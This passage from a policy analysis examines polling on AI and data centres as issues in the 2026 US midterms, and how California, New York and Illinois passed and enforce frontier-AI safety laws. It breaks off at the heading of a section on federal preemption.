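CBS published a similar exit-poll result, that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but it may not be independent of NBC's. CBS News (2025) used an exit poll that the research firm SSRS ran for CBS, ABC, the Associated Press, CNN, Fox and NBC. If the networks kept that arrangement in 2026, the CBS and NBC figures come from the same interviews.

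The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October about what the next Congress should do. Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters' Priorities* reports that 80% of the registered voters surveyed wanted Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, while 68% said the same of ending the war with Iran and 47% of reducing the deficit. The article gives no figure for AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI.

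### Choosing one issue and rating many

Most of the range comes from whether a poll asked voters to choose one issue or rate each one. Pew's percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. The Times let voters name only one, so a voter could tell Pew that AI is very important and tell the Times that the economy will decide her vote without contradicting herself. AI's 44% was also below the 51% average for the issues on Pew's list.

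Rating also involves no trade-off, whereas a voter has to choose one candidate, with all of his positions. If she likes his views on AI but dislikes his views on prices, she has to decide which matters more.

The choice of which answers to count can change a poll result by 30 points. NBC's 56% combines the top two answers, while the Gallup figures count only the top one, "extremely important". UA.News reports that another 30% of Gallup's respondents called the Iran war "very important", so combining the two answers would have raised that issue from 47% to 77%. A similar increase would put AI above 50% in Gallup's poll too. Despite NBC's high percentage, AI finished last in several of the network's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption, according to the Cato Institute.

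Most of these polls also asked about AI and data centres together. Of the four results in the table, only Pew's 44% is about AI alone. Nazzaro and Frazin describe NBC's item as a question about data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered both subjects. A retiree kept awake by cooling fans, a programmer who fears for her job and someone who expects machines to escape human control could all have answered "major factor". The combined wording does not explain why NBC's figure is so far above the others, because Gallup and the Times also combined the two subjects.

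AI ranked low on lists of the issues that mattered to voters, but it was probably rising. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democratic campaigns, surveyed 8,559 people through online panels in January. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, while 6% picked AI or data centres (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). Staff who think voters care little about AI have little reason to spend time on it, and the Times/Siena poll suggests they were right about voters. They were worse at predicting how many candidates would campaign on data centres.

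### The partisan gap

In Pew Research Center's survey, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. But Democratic voters gave higher ratings than Republican voters to 12 of the 16 issues, and on average 59% of them called an issue very important, compared with 46% of Republican voters. By that measure, 13 points of the 20-point gap on AI reflect Democratic voters' general tendency to rate issues as more important, and the other 7 are specific to AI.

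This split depends on which issues Pew listed, though. Without the two most partisan items (investigations into the Trump administration, and environment and climate policy), the average gap falls to 7 points and the part specific to AI grows to 13. Gallup's October poll found the same general pattern, with Democrats rating most issues as more important than Republicans did (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

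Supporters of the party out of power may find more to complain about. In 2022, under a Democratic president, 92% of Republican voters and 65% of Democratic voters told Pew Research Center that the economy was very important to their vote. In 2026, under a Republican president, 82% of Republican voters and 88% of Democratic voters said so. If Democratic voters rate AI as highly important, that may likewise partly reflect dislike of an administration that is friendly to the industry.

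Voters also take up the themes of the party they already support. When a campaign makes an issue prominent, voters who disagree with their candidate on it can either switch candidates or change their minds about the issue. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people and found that voters mostly kept their candidate and adopted the candidate's position.

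This could easily have happened with AI. In the Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and data centres and 40% trusted Democrats more. El País points out that only 82% had a preference, compared with 97% on immigration. Over the autumn, many Democrats campaigned against data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a Hart Research exit poll, publicised by the advocacy group Climate Power after the election, that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. The two polls covered different voters, and Climate Power has an obvious interest in showing that the issue helps Democrats. Still, a shift towards Democrats would be expected if voters had spent the autumn learning their party's position.

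### Whether AI changed any votes

The exit poll could have produced its 56% even if AI had changed no votes. Suppose that out of 100 voters (the figures are invented), 52 vote Democratic and 48 Republican, just as they would have if nobody had mentioned AI. If 34 of the Democratic voters and 22 of the Republican voters call AI a major factor, the total is 56%, and 61% of that group voted Democratic. Cato Institute reports the same pattern in the real exit polls in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, where voters who gave AI and data centres a high rating were more likely to have favoured the Democratic candidate. The pattern is therefore no evidence that AI changed anyone's vote.

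According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted overwhelmingly Republican, so party or some other issue outweighed data centres for them.

CBS News (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the Democratic victory, calling the election a referendum on President Trump. Voters who thought the economy was bad chose Democrats for the House, and most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. The exit polls do not support the view of an analyst at the Amundi Investment Institute who, commenting on a fall in technology shares, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

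The survey evidence that the issue mattered comes mainly from Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), in which researchers describe their August poll of 1,000 American adults. Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, so party affiliation alone doesn't explain the link. The link could still reflect how closely people follow their party. Among self-described Democrats, those who follow the party closely are more likely both to vote for it and to have heard its case against data centres. A single survey also can't show whether people formed their opinion of data centres or their voting intention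 first, and the researchers claim only that the industry's unpopularity "may have contributed" to Republican losses.

Some Republican professionals thought data centres were costing them votes. In Ohio, Democrats attacked Senator Jon Husted for supporting tax breaks for data-centre developers, and he lost to Sherrod Brown. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republican Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor" around Husted's neck. A party committee has no reason to exaggerate its own candidate's weakness in public, so its warning is stronger evidence than the claims of winning campaigners. But Brown's win has other plausible causes, since he had already represented Ohio in the Senate for three terms and was running in a very good year for Democrats.

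The result in Texas is harder to interpret. In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott predicted that the state would be the epicentre of AI development. In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium and won the election. Voters may have cared about data centres and not believed Abbott, or most may have been voting on other issues, in which case his change of position made no difference.

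A convincing test would interview the same people before and after the campaign, or compare counties that had a disputed data-centre project with similar counties without one. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think data centres decided some votes in states such as Ohio. But the national exit poll shows only that a majority of voters, with Democrats probably over-represented among them, called AI and data centres a major factor.

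The result fits both Converse's account of weak attitudes, which predicted that few voters would change their vote over AI, and the idea of limited attention, since prices and a war dominated the campaign. Voters could hardly have expressed a view on frontier AI unless the candidates differed on it. Infobae reports that in September neither party had a unified position on whether or how the federal government should regulate AI. Voters who feared loss of control over advanced models had no obvious party to vote for, although those who objected to a data centre often did.

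### Which harms voters expect

In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked a sample of all adults how likely AI's growth was to lead to various harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who saw a high risk:

| Possible harm | Adults who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
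| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking came first of the five. Frontier laws also address it, though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only very destructive attacks, and most respondents were probably thinking of something smaller, such as stolen passwords. The poll also followed a summer in which an intrusion by AI agents made the news. Extinction, the worst possible outcome of loss of control, came last, and Democrats (40%) were more worried about it than Republicans (24%).

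The third of adults who see a high risk of extinction is nevertheless a far larger share than the fewer than one in a hundred voters who told the Times that AI mattered most to their vote. The two polls had different samples, but even if all 11 Times respondents who chose AI had extinction in mind, they would correspond to only about one in 45 of the people who see a high risk of it. Some respondents may tick "high risk" without believing it in the way they believe that petrol is expensive. Others may believe it but doubt that their member of Congress can do anything about it.

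People also tend to think AI is worse for society than for themselves. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for themselves and 50% called it good for them. In an April Fox News poll, voters who thought AI hurt US job creation outnumbered those who thought it helped by 56% to 21%, but the split was only 30% to 26% for their own lives (Balara, 2026). Voters were most negative about privacy, at 63% to 13%. These answers are close to the conditions under which Downs expected the public to lose interest in a problem.

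Estimates of how many voters expect AI to harm society differ. Coverage of the NBC exit poll put the national share at about two-thirds, but the Cato Institute reported 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. All three states lean Republican, and Republicans worry less about AI, but that explains very little of the difference. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. At those rates, replacing ten Democrats in every hundred voters with ten Republicans would lower the total by only 1.6 points. More likely causes are question wording, the treatment of people with no opinion, or early results that the network later revised. The ABC poll's 57% is close to the three state figures, so the high fifties is a safer estimate than two-thirds.

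Higher figures for public support of regulation usually come from questions that ask voters to choose between safety and speed. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI development. Tim Malloy, an analyst for the poll, described the alternative as a candidate who is "more go, go, go". A voter who would never vote for the other party can still say that guardrails make her more likely to support a candidate. Speed is also the only thing she is asked to weigh against guardrails.

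The same caution applies with more force to polls commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules. In its first poll, in July 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. One question in its June 2026 survey (AIPI, 2026) was about government testing of the most advanced models before release. Respondents read that the tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and then read supporters' case for testing. The answers show how people might respond to a campaign for testing that used those arguments, but not how many voters would think of the subject unprompted.

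### Data centres

Data centres gave voters something visible to object to. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that residents complain about noise, falling property values and heavy use of water and electricity. They also know which building and which company to blame. Researchers may dispute how much a particular data centre raised someone's electricity bill, but the person who pays it notices the loss, whereas she would not notice a three-in-a-billion increase in her risk of dying in an AI-enabled attack.

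Local governments in the United States can also refuse a data centre, since they control much of how owners may use land and usually have to approve such a project. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, told WSHU that towns have a right under planning and zoning rules to turn a project down. By Olson's argument, this gives a resident much more reason to act than she has to write to a senator about frontier models, which was worth four thousandths of a cent to the writer in the earlier example. If she spends an evening at a meeting of her township's board, she may be one of 50 people there, and the building under discussion could affect the value of her house.

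Public opinion turned against data centres within a year. In September 2025, a poll by the climate news site Heatmap found the public evenly divided, with 44% in support (Brookings, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). A year later, the Times/Siena poll found 61% opposed to building them in the United States and 34% in favour (TechRadar, *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*, 2026). Concern about AI's effects on the environment also grew over that year, according to an AP-NORC and University of Chicago poll (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

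Opposition is higher still when the question is about the respondent's own community. It was 76% in NBC's exit poll and 72% in a separate poll that EconoTimes cites. In Quinnipiac's survey, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed a local site. Total opposition was lower in the August survey in Talking Points Memo, at 65%, but a majority in each party was still opposed.

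Pew Research Center asked voters what they thought of leaders who support building data centres nearby, a question that comes closer than most to measuring how strongly voters feel. Of all registered voters, 61% said they disliked such leaders (43% of all registered voters said "a lot") and 8% liked them. Among Republicans, only 44% disliked such leaders, while 42% neither liked nor disliked them. Opposition to data centres did not always make them a top issue. The Free Press Journal cites a Marquette poll in Wisconsin in which voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

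Voters nearly always chose restriction when they could decide directly. The Free Press Journal, citing Ballotpedia and CNBC, counts 41 local measures in 10 states, of which all but one went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. Another tracker, Data Centers on the Ballot, had 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted. The later count of 40 successes is the better guide to the results. Timing cannot fully explain the difference, since 33 and a dozen make about 45, so the trackers must also have included different measures. Talking Points Memo, which also reports 40 approvals out of 41, mentions a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, which another tracker might reasonably leave out.

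The result of 40 out of 41 still overstates national opposition to data centres. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and measures tend to reach the ballot in places where residents have already organised against a project. They also varied widely, and included bans, temporary moratoriums, energy limits, requirements for voter approval and non-binding advisory votes. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that most voters had no data-centre question on their ballots, but also reports that the Democrats who took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms.

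Congress has more say over energy than over local land use, and the parties found some common ground on energy. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill, well above the 60 votes needed to end debate. Senators of both parties have constituents angry about higher electricity prices, which may make such a bill easier to support than one on audits of frontier models.

It is debatable how much of this is about AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods. CBS News offers some support for his view, reporting that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose a local data centre, while those who think it will help society are more open to one.

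When data centre opponents gave reasons in their own words, however, they mentioned the environment more often than distrust of AI. In the Times/Siena poll, 32% of opponents mentioned water or the environment, 21% the effect on local communities and resources, and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI. Since 61% of voters were opposed, that last group is about 11% of all voters. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 13% distrust of AI or its industry. Most opponents might therefore accept a quiet data centre that used little water and paid for its own power, and such a data centre could train the same models.

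Most opponents do not want to stop construction altogether. In the Times/Siena poll, 56% of opponents preferred limits to a ban, according to Infobae, and 38% wanted a total ban, according to TechRadar. Since 61% of voters were opposed, about 34% of all voters favored limits and 23% favored a ban.

Local refusals can also push a project elsewhere without changing how its owner behaves. The Free Press Journal cites analysts who expect some developers to move to other states, and the Cato Institute mentions a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia. A township that keeps out a data centre spares its residents the noise and the demand for water, but it gains no power to see an AI developer's safety tests or require an audit.

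## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

Legislatures in California, and then in New York and Illinois, have taken some of the power over AI developers that townships lack, although few voters were asking them to. Most Californians worry about AI, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that their most common concerns included privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity. Of these, only cybersecurity overlaps much with the frontier laws, which mainly address weapons, very destructive cyberattacks and loss of control.

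### SB 1047

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon the model helped build. From 2026, they would also have needed an independent audit every year, and the attorney general would have been entitled to see the full report, according to the official digest on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site. The attorney general could also have sued developers whose models caused critical harm.

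AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* names supporters of the bill, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Los Angeles Times and the Service Employees International Union. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also signed a letter in favour. Opponents included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many start-ups and investors. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page of objections collected by the industry group Chamber of Progress, lists the California Chamber of Commerce and quotes the AI Alliance, which called the requirements technically infeasible. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic lobbied for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

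### The rival polls

People disagreed about both what the bill said and whether it was wise. Brookings (2024) noted that descriptions of it ranged from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and that some of the dispute might come from misrepresentations of the text. Pollsters also had to describe the bill, and their descriptions produced opposite results, with more support than opposition in some polls and the reverse in another.

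| Poll (2024) | What respondents read about the bill | Arguments included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer had not taken appropriate precautions | For and against | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | A new state agency to determine how AI models can be developed, and large fines for small start-ups | Against only | 28% | 46% |
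| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general | For and against | 62% | 25% |

AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) presented supporters' argument that future models might help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also presented opponents' reply that this was fear-mongering, and that red tape would drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. But the survey's description of the bill favored support, because few people would excuse a company that caused a catastrophe after failing to take precautions.

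The August poll came from Adam Rosenblatt of the polling firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs away. They read no argument for the bill. Wiener, quoted in The American Prospect, called it a "push poll question" about a "made-up bill". He had a point about the start-ups, since few small companies can spend $100 million training a model.

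AIPI ran another survey in early August, and its *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* reports 65% in support and 25% against. If the two August samples were comparable, at least 37% of people would have supported the bill under one wording but not the other. Converse would expect this of people who have hardly thought about a subject.

The September poll is the fairest of the three, because AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who was sceptical of regulating AI. The question about the bill began with opponents' arguments that it could concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI. Rosenblatt's result suggests that arguments about jobs and bureaucracy sway voters more, but the question mentioned neither. A modest majority of voters probably supported the bill, though 62% may be somewhat high.

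That majority had little political force. In AIPI's July survey, 52% wanted Newsom to sign the bill and 14% wanted a veto, but 47% said their own representative's support for it would not affect their vote.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but that its rules should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

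Newsom asked for that evidence from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's report, published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that states protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that third parties assess the risks. Wiener had begun the year with SB 53, a narrow bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so the bill Newsom received followed much of the group's advice.

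SB 53 left out SB 1047's most demanding duties. It does not require developers to hold back a dangerous model or be able to shut it down, and it does not let the attorney general sue over the catastrophe itself. A late amendment in September 2025 also removed third-party audits, although the experts had favoured outside assessment. The law kept the framework, the reports and the whistleblower protections. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review.

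SB 53 also kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had criticised the earlier bill for singling out large models. This suggests that he objected less to the threshold than to the duties attached to it. But a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, and SB 53 requires the state to review the threshold every year.

The new duties required little extra work from the leading companies. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating other governments' rules and noted that it had just announced that it planned to sign the European Union's code of practice, which already contained similar requirements. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

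### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. An industry-funded group attacked Bores when he later ran for Congress. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers would have had to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before releasing it, and could not have released one that did. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also lists an annual independent audit among the bill's requirements.

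New York's governor has unusual bargaining power over a bill that both chambers have passed. She can agree to sign it on the condition that legislators pass changes, known as a chapter amendment, in the next session. If they refuse, she can veto the bill, and overriding her takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Governor Kathy Hochul held the RAISE Act for six months before signing it on 19 December 2025 under such an agreement. The legislature finished passing the changes on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

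Changes to New York's RAISE Act removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law now applies mainly to developers with revenue above $500 million and defines catastrophic risk much as California does. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) doesn't mention an audit in its guide to the main requirements.

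The sponsors did get two provisions that California lacks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT, which can write further rules without new legislation. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

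A new office can matter more than the duties in the law's original text if it has expert staff and uses its power to make rules. It can also do very little, and a later governor could deliberately limit what it does.

### Illinois requires audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, copies much of the California and New York laws but goes further than either by requiring an annual independent audit. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Shumaker explains that the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and that the public gets a redacted summary. A ban on material false statements starts in January 2027, and the requirements for audits, frameworks and incident reports start a year later.

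The bill passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard for what counts as safe. Legislators kept the audits but, as concessions, moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, protected companies' proprietary information, and stated that the law does not let private citizens sue.

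The sponsors presented the harms as immediate. Representative Daniel Didech said that AI had already inspired a mass shooting and been used to attack a municipal water utility. Senator Mary Edly-Allen said that lawmakers could not repeat their approach to social media, which they had left largely alone until recently. The memory of social media may have partly substituted for identifiable victims in prompting lawmakers to act.

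### California's laws on auditors

TechNet's complaint about missing standards has some merit, since an audit means little if auditors can choose their own tests. California has begun to address this problem, though it does not require frontier developers to be audited. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

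California's SB 813 tells the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It explicitly does not require developers to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers have a legal incentive to do so, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody yet knows how much weight judges will give an audit.

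Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts an audit needed to comply with California law to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes independence rules, such as bans on auditors evaluating their own earlier work or assigning someone who was responsible for the subject being audited at the audited company within the past 12 months. SB 53 does not require an audit, so for now these rules would apply to few audits of frontier safety.

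SB 813 had been in the legislature since February 2025, well before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. The advocacy organisation Fathom sponsored it, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, when it would still have set up a new state commission. At the end of August, the Senate approved the final version, without the commission, by 37 to 0. The breach may have won over some of the opponents, or they may have objected only to the commission.

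### The laws compared

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Private right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California, in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No, though whistleblowers who sue over retaliation can recover legal fees |
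| **RAISE** (New York, January 2027) | Same thresholds | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | Attorney general, with DIGIT overseeing developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| **SB 315** (Illinois, 2027 and 2028) | Same thresholds | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, annual audit | Attorney general | $3 million per violation | No |
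| **SB 813** (California, January 2027) | Auditors who seek state designation | Show expertise and independence, report annually | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | None created, but an audit can be evidence in a lawsuit |
| **AB 1405** (California, registration compulsory from 2029) | Auditors doing work needed under state law | Register, stay independent, keep records for ten years | Government Operations Agency, which can refer cases to the attorney general | Removal from the registry | Enforcement runs through the state |

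The three frontier laws also require a report within 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Their fines are small relative to developers' revenue. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that makes just over $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity or a court order would probably worry them more.

### What got the laws passed

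Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states, so sponsors did not need to win over an opposing party. One-party control did not guarantee enactment, since Newsom vetoed a fellow Democrat's bill. Not all Republicans oppose such laws, and most of those in the Illinois legislature must have voted for SB 315. In Utah, which Republicans control, Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.

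California got a second bill because Wiener persisted, and Newsom's veto of the first shaped most of its contents. Anthropic's endorsement also helped by undercutting the claim that no developer could accept the rules. In New York, the sponsors got their bill through the legislature against industry opposition, and the governor then decided how much of it to keep. Illinois legislators could start from two existing laws and had the support of two leading developers before they voted. California's SB 813 owed more to organised advocates, though KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed both auditor laws.

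The passage of these laws fits Wilson's entrepreneurial politics better than it fits a simple version of Olson's theory. Each law had a sponsor who acted on behalf of people who weren't demanding it. But the laws passed most easily where the companies that had to pay to comply agreed to them.

Frontier laws are also a tiny part of what states do about AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The association wants a single national standard, so it has reason to stress the number of state bills. It published its count in November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so SB 53 is the only law in the table above that could be among the 131. Many state AI laws deal with narrower subjects,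 such as deepfakes and companion chatbots, or with automated decisions, as Colorado's AI Act does.

### Did low salience help?

Low salience may make technical laws easier to pass. If few voters are watching, legislators can trade concessions on details such as definitions and deadlines without appearing to betray their side, and party leaders have little reason to impose a party position. Companies can explain how a rule would burden them, and legislators can respond. The near-unanimous votes in Illinois support this view, as do the amendments that met concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and a safety group. It also fits the finding of Jacobson and colleagues that state AI policy began as bipartisan and then became partisan.

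Culpepper's account of quiet politics suggests that companies could remove the duties they most disliked because nobody outside the negotiations was paying attention. New York is the best evidence for this. Legislators voted in public for a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but the governor and legislative leaders removed it in private talks. In all three states, the laws mostly require developers to describe what they do and keep to it. They don't allow state officials to stop a release or injured people to sue.

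Illinois counts against the strongest version of this argument, because legislators there added audits while the subject still drew little public attention and a trade group was objecting. But the audits are milder than those SB 1047 would have required, because they check a company against its own plan rather than against duties set by the state.

SB 1047 was by far the most publicised of these bills and the only one to fail. The attention came mostly from companies, researchers, politicians and journalists, while polls showed that voters had no strong views. The bill's defeat is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if voters cared.

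Governors also have a reason to go easy on the AI industry even when voters are paying attention, because they would worry about losing the money it brings to their states. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related investment brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026 and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

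On 18 September 2026, after the breach and nine days after signing laws that left audits voluntary, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward the deadlines for setting up the auditor scheme. The order also asked for advice by 16 November on placing independent auditors inside frontier companies, on a government-verified "kill switch", and on extending incident reports to loss of control. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. Greater attention therefore seems to have led him to reconsider one of the lost duties, as Culpepper would predict, although a request for advice commits him to very little.

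On this evidence, low salience probably made it easier to pass some law but harder to pass a strong one. Supporters of the laws can reasonably argue that even a weak law, unlike a vetoed bill, creates offices, reports and auditors that a later legislature can build on. The Illinois audits give this argument some support.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier laws in force. In February 2026, within six weeks of it taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under it, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be embarrassing because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

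Attorney General Rob Bonta later opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), lists his office's other work on AI, including legal advisories, an investigation of xAI's Grok and letters to companies. It mentions no penalty under SB 53.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, both based on older, more general laws: California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. OpenAI's spokesperson said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singled the company out over a problem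 every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The older laws offer Bonta remedies beyond the fines available under SB 53. In this lawsuit, as well as fines, he is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines he seeks are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, while a single fine under SB 53 can reach $1 million.

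New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect.

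## The fight in Congress over overriding state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress first tried to override state AI laws in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, using a tax and spending bill.

### The ten-year moratorium

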